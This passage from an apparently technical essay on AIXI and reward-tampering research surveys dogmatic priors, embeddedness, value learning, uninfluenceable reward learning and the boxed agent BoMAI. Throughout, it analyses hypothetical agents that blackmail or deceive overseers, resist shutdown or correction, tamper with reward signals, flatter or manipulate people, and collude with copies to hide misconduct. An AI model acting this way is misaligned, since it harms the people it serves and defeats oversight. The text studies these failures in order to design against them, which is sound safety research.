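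A looser dogma, in which $\nu$ punishes only forbidden actions, would be more useful. The same arithmetic applies, so AIXI would pick the most rewarding permitted action as long as it was worth more than $\varepsilon$. But the designers would need a program that recognises every manipulative action, because AIXI would find any rewarding one that the program missed.

The dogma also fails when the agent expects little reward from obeying. Suppose the overseers are going to switch AIXI off after one more day of honest work, and its discount factor is 0.99. Obeying is worth $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$, while resisting could be worth up to 0.0099 if it would secure full reward from then on. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would keep AIXI obedient in this case. But no value of $\varepsilon$ is small enough once the agent expects no further reward from obeying, because any chance of successful resistance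 is then worth more.

A single mistake could permanently end the dogma, because the environment $\nu$ always gives a reward of 0 after disobedience. If the agent disobeys once and receives any other reward, $\nu$ is ruled out. AIXI wouldn't disobey by accident, but a real approximation might, and that agent would then be an ordinary reward maximiser.

### What the prior leaves of the manipulation argument

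Leike and Hutter's theorem applies equally well to a policy of constant blackmail, so it gives no reason to expect AIXI to be honest. It does show that whether AIXI would manipulate its overseers depends on its prior. Even such a powerful learner may never discover that manipulation brings more reward, because it may never try it. But under every prior, AIXI makes a threat if it expects more reward from that than from any other action. AIXI's actions therefore still follow from its beliefs, but the facts about people don't determine what those beliefs are.

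A prior that wasn't designed to prevent manipulation is unlikely to do so. Suppose an honest policy takes a million bits to describe. An ordinary universal machine then gives a weight of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to the environment in which reward ends for ever if the agent departs from that policy. A program of about the same length describes an environment in which departing from the policy brings reward for ever. Neither noticeably affects AIXI's choices. Simpler hypotheses, such as one in which reward ends for ever after one particular button press, have more weight, but there is no reason to expect them to penalise manipulation in particular.

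However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because the probability distribution it needed doesn't exist. Another option is to require a short translator to or from some reference machine, but the same problem then arises in choosing the reference machine.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources as a possible remedy. If those sources included records of human life, the agent would start with plenty of evidence about how people respond to flattery and threats. It would then be less likely to hold a false belief that happened to protect its overseers.

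Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss Lattimore's BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine its designers choose. To achieve this, it has to try actions it considers likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Such an agent would correct a false belief that threats never work, but it might do so by threatening someone.

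### An agent outside its world

The second objection is that AIXI assumes a Cartesian boundary, meaning that the environment affects it only through its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. But any machine that ran an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that other objects could damage.

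Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger, who represents his own view and Yudkowsky's, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Bensinger suggests that if AIXI dropped an anvil on its own body, it might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had learned about its camera, it might even expect to see more clearly once the lens was out of the way. People who watch others die conclude that they can die too, because they think of themselves as similar to those others. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't draw this conclusion, however many destroyed machines it sees.

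Xia suggests teaching AIXI to avoid danger by punishing it whenever it gets close. Bensinger replies that trainers can only punish what they recognise as deadly, and that small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Xia then proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will fear returning there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger expects this fear either to spread to harmless things or to disappear once AIXI tests it. A dogmatic prior could produce a fear that does neither, but designers would have to build that fear in instead of teaching it.

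Xia also proposes representing death as a program that stops. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops this idea mathematically. AIXI's probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. On this interpretation, AIXI can take death into account without an explicit concept of it.

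Bensinger replies to Xia that AIXI would still consider death unlikely. He argues that for any program that reproduces the agent's whole past and then stops, a simpler one reproduces the same past and continues. The results of Martin and colleagues partly support him. Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and to one that is identical except for a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After 22 steps, AIXI considers the safe world about ten times as likely as the risky one, and after 44 steps about a hundred times. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky world, and it can't learn from that.

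This doesn't make AIXI reckless about every danger. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, it hasn't survived any risk there, so it can go on believing that jumping would kill it, even though it in effect expects to live for ever.

Hutter has since become less sure of this reading. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Cole Wyeth write that they know of no strong arguments that these missing probabilities tend to coincide with a chance of death. Nothing in the mathematics connects a program stopping with the anvil landing. Bensinger was therefore wrong if he meant that AIXI has no hypothesis that could stand for death, but he had good reason to doubt that it would assign death realistic probabilities.

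### What AIXI cannot change about itself

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed with a small game that the boundary can also reduce the reward an agent gets. A robot carries cargo worth \$1 and meets another agent, Omega, whose cargo is worth \$100. Omega will trade only if it can see from the first eight registers of the robot's memory that the robot has committed itself to the exchange. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can't make that commitment because it controls only its output register and always runs the same program. It never gets the \$100, however long it trains, while a short program written for the game gets it every time.

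In a second game, the robot's partner measures the heat from the robot's computer. Both players earn 2 if they cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting its partner, but finding out how takes a long computation. A cautious partner defects whenever the robot heats up, and then both earn 1. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it always heats up and earns 1.

One reply is that AIXItl could win the first game from outside by writing the robot's program. Soares agreed, but pointed out that any agent people build will be inside the world. He also agreed that AIXI would tamper with its physical input channel to get higher rewards. The Cartesian boundary separates AIXI's computation from its environment, but the wire that carries its reward is part of that environment.

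These games describe a real weakness in a manipulative agent. If overseers see only AIXI's actions, it can act innocently while it prepares to blackmail them. If they can read its memory, they may see the plan, and AIXI can't make itself look innocent by ceasing to plan. It might still learn that its overseers become suspicious for no apparent reason, and respond by interfering with their equipment. The argument that AIXI would deceive people is therefore weaker when overseers can inspect and understand the agent's computation.

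The boundary has mixed effects on reward seizure. AIXI has reason to protect the camera and cables that carry its reward, because damage to them is an ordinary event in its environment. It may have much less reason to protect the computer it runs on, so it might let people switch it off, or destroy itself while rewiring its reward. In the warehouse example, the risk of losing all future reward made blackmail less attractive, but that risk won't deter AIXI if it doesn't expect to be switched off. AIXI can learn to expect zeros in response to a threat, and be deterred by them, because it would still receive percepts, but it may fail to anticipate that overseers will switch it off instead.

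### Putting the agent into its own model

The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, joint AIXI, which treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter proved one failure in about the simplest environment possible, which returns each action to the agent as its next percept. Some infinite sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably certain of this rule. But an adversary would have to choose these sequences, which are incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. A standard correction, which makes joint AIXI's probabilities add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment in its class. Whether this extends to random environments is an open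 problem.

This difficulty arises because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so no hypothesis exactly describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. This is a case of the grain-of-truth problem from game theory. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners require them to give some weight, a grain of truth, to what is really happening.

Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. The first player works out its best response to everything on its list, but this response may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so may change its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Each addition can make another one necessary. To avoid this, each player's list must already contain the other player's best response.

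*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, provides such a list using a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. Agents that use the oracle can give some weight to the true behaviour of other agents as powerful as themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

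Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle, as an excellent answer to the problem of embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could approximate the agent's behaviour ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical game theory, a rational player defects even against an exact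 copy of itself, whereas the embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

This agent still maximises reward, so placing it inside its own model doesn't remove its reason to manipulate people. Doing so could even make some forms of oversight less reliable. If overseers use one copy of a system to check another, each copy might conceal misconduct because it expects the other to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues present cooperation between similar agents as a benefit, but people would not benefit from cooperation that hides misconduct from them.

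Embedding can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI with a dogmatic prior believes that disobedience would stop its reward. An embedded agent can also treat its own disobedience as evidence that it was in a low-reward universe all along. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some belief of this kind makes the policy the agent's best response. They note that random exploration could overcome such beliefs but might lead the agent to incapacitate itself.

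### Why human overseers remain predictable

The grain-of-truth problem limits how well AIXI can predict its equals, which its human overseers are not. If a computer could simulate the physics of a brain, then AIXI's hypotheses include a program that describes how each overseer would respond to each of AIXI's actions. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI's environments can contain computable biological intelligences. They mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may require incomputable physics, but the assumption that computers can simulate physical processes is widely accepted. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger also grants that AIXI could predict human brains as accurately as anyone.

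AIXI can model an overseer even if she tries to predict AIXI in turn. She makes her guesses with a computable brain, so a program that describes her can include those guesses and how she acts on them, without an endless loop. This no longer works if another AIXI advises her, or if she responds to what she reads in AIXI's memory instead of to what it does, because her behaviour would then depend on something that none of AIXI's hypotheses fully describes.

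Real agents face a version of this problem even with unaided people, because they can't store a complete model of a human brain. An overseer with an equally capable AI assistant would be even harder to predict. This would make real agents less accurate manipulators than AIXI, though blackmail like that in the warehouse doesn't need a complete model. The Cartesian boundary is therefore a stronger reason to doubt predictions about how AIXI would protect its own hardware than to doubt predictions about how it would treat people who see only its actions.

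## Replacing the reward with a goal about the world

If AIXI misbehaves because it maximises a number it receives, designers could give it something else to maximise. Its prediction and planning work with other ways of scoring histories, so designers would only have to replace the sum of rewards in the equation. The proposals below all try to make the agent aim at a real result, so that it gains nothing from a false report of success. A short horizon would keep the same goal but limit how far ahead the agent pursues it.

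A household robot shows how the proposals differ. Its owner rates its work in an app, which sends the robot a number between 0 and 1. Every evening, the robot can clean the kitchen, flatter her or edit her feedback.

| What the robot does | Kitchen afterwards | Number it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans | Clean | 0.8 |
| Flatters its owner | Dirty | 0.9 |
| Edits the feedback | Dirty | 1 |

A robot that maximises this number edits the feedback. If the designers manage to secure the app, it flatters her instead.

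### Utility computed from the agent's own model

Hibbard got his idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model of the world. His observations matter because they keep that model accurate, so a faked view of happy dogs would be no use to him.

His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment, the single program that best explains its history. (AIXI keeps a mixture of all programs.) The program has internal states, such as the condition of the kitchen, which the agent's observations only partly reveal. If $h$ is a history of actions and observations, and $z$ is a history of internal states, the utility of $h$ is

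$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $u_q$ scores what happens in the modelled world, and $P(z \mid h, q)$ is the probability that $z$ happened, given everything the agent has done and observed. If $u_q$ is 1 when the kitchen is clean and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is the probability that the kitchen is clean. The robot therefore cleans, because cleaning scores close to 1 and flattery and editing score close to 0.

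The robot also has no reason to play a recording of a clean kitchen to its own camera. The history $h$ includes the robot's actions, so the model attributes the picture to the recording. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its score depended only on observations.

Hibbard worked through two small examples in which the agent could overwrite its own observations. In the first, it scored a point whenever it matched a hidden variable in a partly random environment. It could do so 99 per cent of the time if it kept watching, but only half the time if it overwrote what it saw. In the second, the figures were 87.5 and 50 per cent. The agent kept watching in both cases because it needed accurate information to choose well. The argument depends on the randomness, because an agent in a deterministic world that it had already learned would no longer need to observe it.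 Even there, overwriting its observations wouldn't raise its score.

To give an agent a goal about the world, its designers have to identify the things the goal refers to inside the agent's model. The agent learns that model itself, so they can't know in advance how it will represent anything. Hibbard's example of a goal, that John Smith is healthy, requires a description that will match both John Smith and his health in whatever model the agent learns. Retraining can also break the match. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a model stores 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

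A goal about the world can also be about the wrong part of it. For example, "the app shows a rating of 1" is a fact about the world, and a robot with that goal edits the app. Everitt and Hutter (2016) show formally in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function on states removes the incentive for self-deception if it ignores the state of the agent's sensors, but that some utility functions directly assign high utility to tampering with them. Similarly, a robot whose goal is that its owner feels pleased might well flatter the owner.

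### Learning which utility function is right

Few owners could write down everything they want from a robot. Dewey's value learners therefore start with many possible utility functions and use experience to work out which is right. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes his definition, which gives each function a probability that depends on the agent's history. In the notation used here, the agent chooses

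$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories that might follow action $a$. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the weights on the utility functions are the ones that would hold if that future came about.

These future weights give the agent a reason to ask questions. Suppose the owner wants either the kitchen or the study cleaned, the robot considers both equally likely, and it has time for only one room. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If asking her takes a tenth of the evening, and the robot then cleans nine tenths of the right room, asking is worth 0.9. A robot that judged every future by today's even odds would have no reason to ask, because it would still give the two rooms equal weight after she answered.

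Whether the robot flatters its owner depends on $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that turns experience into beliefs about what she wants. If the rule takes into account that a flattered owner gives high ratings whatever she wants, the robot learns nothing from a rating obtained by flattery and gains nothing by flattering her. But if the rule takes every rating at face value, the robot treats a high rating after flattery as evidence that she wanted the kitchen left dirty. Dewey's formula works with either rule, so the designers have to supply the right one.

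### A constraint on the agent's actions

Everitt and Hutter showed that the naive rule does badly. In their model, the owner has a fixed utility function that the robot doesn't know. When the world is in state $s$, she gives the reward that this function assigns to $s$, but the robot may receive a different reward $r$ if something alters the signal.

The robot has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts what its actions will do and what reward it will receive. $C$ gives the probability that each utility function $u$ is the owner's. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, the robot discards every function that doesn't assign exactly $r$ to $s$. The value of an action is then

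$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

This value learner behaves exactly like a reward maximiser, although its formula averages $u(s)$ and so looks like a goal about the world. Every remaining function assigns $r$ to $s$, so the average of $u(s)$ over those functions is $r$, and the formula reduces to expected reward.

Suppose the robot considers only two kinds of owner. With probability 0.9, she rates a clean kitchen 0.8 and a dirty one 0. With probability 0.1, she hates people moving her things, so she gives 1 if the robot leaves the kitchen alone and 0 if it cleans. Cleaning has an expected value of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the robot leaves the kitchen dirty and edits the feedback to 1, only the second kind of owner fits the evidence, so the robot becomes certain that she wanted the kitchen left alone and values what it did at 1. In Everitt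 and Hutter's own example, a chess program that is probably meant to win loses on purpose, sets its sensor to report full reward, and then concludes that losing was the goal.

Their remedy is to permit an action only if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The robot may take an action only if the reward it predicts matches what its uncertain beliefs about the owner would lead it to expect. This constraint forbids both editing the feedback and flattering the owner, without the designers having to list either as cheating. If the robot edits the feedback, it is certain to receive a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that a dirty kitchen deserves a 1. If it flatters the owner, it predicts a reward of 0.9, which neither kind of owner would give for a dirty kitchen.

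Everitt and Hutter prove that for the permitted actions, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The received reward is no longer part of the calculation. Cleaning is worth 0.72 and leaving the kitchen alone 0.1, so the robot cleans. It can still learn, because an honest rating of 0.8 rules out the possibility that the owner hates people moving her things. The constraint only prevents the robot from choosing an action because it can predict which belief the evidence will support. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

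They also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the highest reward. The constrained agent worked out the probabilities of ten possible utility functions from two states in which the designers knew the sensor was accurate. In most versions of the experiment, the constraint then left the agent only states with an accurate sensor to choose from.

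The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter called the result a tentative starting point. The constraint is also very strict. A real robot always sees some small chance that the app will malfunction, and if it can foresee a faulty rating, the two probabilities no longer match exactly, so it might have no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter suggest investigating whether the probabilities could be required to match only on average or approximately.

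The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the beliefs in $C$. Suppose the designers derive them from evenings they consider honest, but the robot flattered the owner on some of those evenings. If one of the possible utility functions values flattery, the robot may learn to expect a high rating when the kitchen is dirty and the owner has been flattered. The constraint would then permit flattery.

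### Judging the future by the present reward function

A simpler proposal goes back to Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Suppose the robot contains a program that computes its reward by counting clean surfaces, and the robot can edit this program. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward for the state of the house at time $t$ under the program's settings at that time. At time $k$, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise

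$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

so it gains by changing the settings to ones that always give full reward. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The robot judges every future evening by its current program. That program assigns no value to a dirty kitchen, regardless of what an edited version would assign, so the robot cleans.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when the owner wants to change the program. Suppose the program mistakenly rewards polished silver, and she will correct it after the first of 30 evenings. A robot that takes into account that it will behave differently after the correction expects 30 evenings of polished silver if it avoids her and one if it doesn't, so it avoids her. A second version plans as if its present goal will control all its later actions. It has no reason to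 avoid her or seek her out, so it polishes silver on the first evening, accepts the correction and cleans the kitchen from then on.

The paper illustrates this in a small grid world where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a program that rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects the program, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. The agent that foresees its own change of behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores the change doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds as intended.

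However, an agent that ignores future changes to its program won't protect the program from accidents. The result also assumes that the program influences the world only through the agent's actions. If the neighbours could read the program, the robot might edit it to look more cooperative.

Schmidhuber's principle protects the program but not the information it uses. If the program takes the owner's rating from the app, a forged rating of 1 gets the full score under the current settings, so the robot forges one. It may also flatter the owner. The paper therefore suggests combining the principle with Hibbard's, so that the current program judges what the robot believes about the kitchen.

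### When changing people changes the evidence

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to change the goal by changing the people. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) established when this is a problem for some types of agent, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. He later pointed out that such a machine might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, as in his example of the machine that performs brain surgery on the person it serves.

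His later design learns a model of each person and has the simulated person grade possible futures from 0 to 1. The simplest version simulates the person as she would be in the future she is grading. In the household example, the owner would give the dirty kitchen 0.9 after being flattered and 1 after brain surgery, so the robot would choose surgery.

Hibbard's solution is to let people as they are now grade the future. The utility function then has three arguments: the history $h_m$ from which the agent learned its model, the history $h_x$ at the end of which people give their grades, and the possible future $h'$ that they grade. In its basic form it is

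$$u(h_m, h_x, h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_m)\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)\big(h_d(z')\big)$$

$D$ is the set of people, $h_d(z')$ is what happens to person $d$ in the future $z'$, and $u_d(h_x)$ is how that person would grade those events at the end of $h_x$. The agent sets $h_x$ equal to $h_m$, so nothing it does later can affect the grades. If today's owner gives 0.8 to a future with a clean kitchen and 0.1 to a future in which surgery has made her love a dirty kitchen, the robot cleans the kitchen.

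Hibbard closed some related loopholes. The set $D$ contains only the people who exist when the agent starts, so the agent gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please. Anyone who dies counts as 0 instead of dropping out of the average, so the agent can't raise the average by killing dissatisfied people. He also gave more weight to improvements for people with low grades.

The simulated people grade each future after exploring it briefly, through sights and sounds that the agent's model generates, rather than living in it. Their position is much like that of the inspectors in Armstrong's siren worlds, and an agent that searches for the highest grades may find a future that looks good only on a short tour. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard conceded that visualising a future differs from experiencing it, and that he couldn't prove his agent would avoid all unintended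 behaviour. He still expected it not to cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction close to the lowest possible grade. That expectation is reasonable if the model is accurate and the tour shows the extinction.

### Keeping up with people who change

People's values change, and Hibbard didn't want machines to enforce the prejudices of past centuries. But if the agent regularly updates whose grades it uses, it may try to prevent the updates, because they would change its goal. If it expects to serve whatever people will want after it acts, it has a reason to change what they want.

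Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposed using people's values just before each action, and giving no value to actions that make people easier to please. The agent compares how people would grade the same events before and after the action:

$$\delta = \text{grade by people after the action} - \text{grade by people before it}$$

If the owner would have given the evening 0.1 before the flattery and gives it 0.9 afterwards, $\delta$ is 0.8 and the flattery counts as 0. Hibbard suggested three versions of the rule. The strictest rejects an action if $\delta$ is positive at any later time, and the other two use its average or its trend.

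The rule doesn't distinguish manipulation from other ways of changing people. If the robot taught its owner to enjoy opera, she would grade her evenings at the opera higher than before, so the lessons would count as 0 too. The agent also has to predict which future actions would have such effects by generalising from past ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would always generalise correctly, but thought it might be possible to estimate the probability.

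### Learning that the agent can't rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* takes a more general approach and asks which learning processes an agent can manipulate. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ runs over the possible environments. The environment determines which reward function is right, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. A weaker condition, that the process is unriggable, requires the expected reward function to be the same whatever policy the agent follows.

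In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. By the standard that answer sets, becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals the same fact.

If the mother would certainly say banker and the father would certainly say doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also loses the child one point in either career. Asking her then scores 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. Asking the mother is worse by both standards, but a child who maximises the learned reward asks her anyway, because the banker's standard then applies and the child gets 9 instead of 1.

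If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected result is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks. An unriggable process can still be dangerous if it is influenceable. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it will try to make its opponent win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, but the program reverses it because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

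An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and the paper proves that an unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. It also describes a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, in which the agent uses the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The household robot could work out what its owner would have said if it had spent the week in its charging dock. Flattering the owner can't change that answer, so the robot gains nothing from it.

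*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent may ignore a real correction if the owner wouldn't have made it while the robot was in its dock. Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't stop an agent from seeking more information, and the agent might interrogate its owner forcefully to get it. The paper suggests letting people replace the learning process and designing the agent to ignore the possibility that they will, so that it has no reason to stop them.

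### AIXI with other utility functions

Most of these designs use simpler models than AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI itself to a wide class of utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter were partly motivated by the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever kind of reward they gave it. Their agent keeps AIXI's universal beliefs but chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

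$$V^{\pi}_{u} = \int u \; dP^{\pi}$$

where $u$ assigns a utility to every complete history, and $P^{\pi}$ is the probability of each history if the agent follows $\pi$.

They prove that an optimal policy exists if $u$ is continuous. Continuity means that events far enough in the future can hardly change a history's utility. Ordinary discounted reward has this property. Without it, there may be no best policy, as with Hutter's agent that kept postponing its holiday. Suppose the robot can serve its owner a bottle of wine only once, and serving it on evening $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more evening is always better, but a robot that waits forever gets nothing.

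Designers also have to decide what a history is worth if a hypothesis stops making predictions partway through. They can treat this as the agent's death, as Martin and colleagues did, or as complete ignorance about what comes next, in which case they assume the worst possible continuation. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action pays 1 per step, while a risky one pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the history each time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the end means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because that is the smallest reward in this environment. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

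For suitable utility functions, the second option also makes the value of the best policy easier to compute, in the sense that a program can approximate it ever more closely from below. But Wyeth and Hutter don't think this is enough reason to choose it, since ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Their results show that a universal agent can pursue many goals other than reward, but they don't identify a safe one. Ordinary AIXI is still a special case of their agent.

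### Who supplies the utility function

Hibbard's first design needs a description of the goal that fits the agent's model. Dewey's needs a rule for learning from experience, and Everitt and Hutter's needs a starting probability for each possible utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* says that its methods leave open how to specify a good reward function.

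People may not be able to identify such a goal by introspection. Hibbard describes experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men explained why they had chosen it. He concluded that machines should learn human values statistically, as translation programs learn languages from examples instead of from linguists' rules. But Armstrong and Mindermann found that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell which ones reflect what they want and which are mistakes.

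An incomplete goal can bring manipulation back even if the agent never falsifies anything about its success. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the kitchen is clean at midnight. When the owner cooks, the robot gets the kitchen clean in time on 80 per cent of evenings. If it falsely convinces her that the cooker leaks gas, she eats out and the kitchen is always clean. Hibbard's first design would tell this lie if it had this utility function. So would a robot that judges the future by a present reward function that counts only clean surfaces. The three-argument version might not, because today's owner could object to a future in which a machine deceives her, but only if her short tour of the clean kitchen shows her why she no longer cooks there.

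## Limiting how far the agent plans and departs from human conduct

Designers who can't specify a goal to replace the reward can keep the reward and restrict the agent instead. They can make the agent ignore everything after a certain time, so that it never gains from influencing the outside world, or they can keep its behaviour close to what a trusted person would do. Michael Cohen has worked on both approaches, often with Hutter.

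### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls its agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room. An operator in the room reads the text it displays on a screen and replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises the total reward of the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

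If BoMAI persuaded the operator to seize a power station after leaving the room, the power station would be of no use to it, because it would already have received all the reward it is designed to maximise. In the longer version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that would keep information in. It is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage to block radio waves. They think a large company could afford it.

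BoMAI doesn't run its own experiments. In some episodes a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses all the actions while BoMAI learns from the results. The probability of such an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the expected information gain, or how much BoMAI expects the episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor. The designers choose the constant $\eta$.

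The first theorem is that the squares of these probabilities, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected total, because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and every exploratory episode is likely to reduce it. The mentor may still lead occasional episodes forever. If the probability in episode $i$ were $i^{-0.6}$, which the theorem allows, she would lead about 626 of the first million. The second theorem is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because people miss most of what their observations could teach them, but they have no proof. Both theorems assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

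### What BoMAI has to believe

The room makes BoMAI harmless to the outside world only if BoMAI's world-model predicts that influencing that world won't increase its reward. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, so the model might instead predict that BoMAI could trick the operator into starting something that later changes that number. Ordinary training can't rule this hypothesis out, as with the box and the camera.

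Cohen and colleagues therefore build a bias into the prior. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program with two memories. The first is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The second is available during an episode, and each extra bit of it multiplies the hypothesis's starting weight by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.1, a program that needs 20 more bits of this second memory than another starts with $10^{-20}$ of the other's weight, other things being equal.

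A program must output each reward during the episode, so to make the reward depend on outside events, it would have to simulate them in the expensive memory. A program that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that simulation for later. The safety theorem is that as the factor approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will eventually rely only on benign models approaches 1. In a benign model, an episode's rewards don't depend on any effects that BoMAI's actions in that episode have outside the room.

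The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption. They looked for evidence on a public leaderboard of learning programs for simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest hidden layer with the number of variables describing the task. Width generally rose with the number of variables, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24.

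This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues present it only as a sign that the assumption is testable. An easier version of the same walker, also with 24 variables, needed only 400 units. The networks also had to choose good actions, whereas the assumption is about programs that predict. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of that kind.

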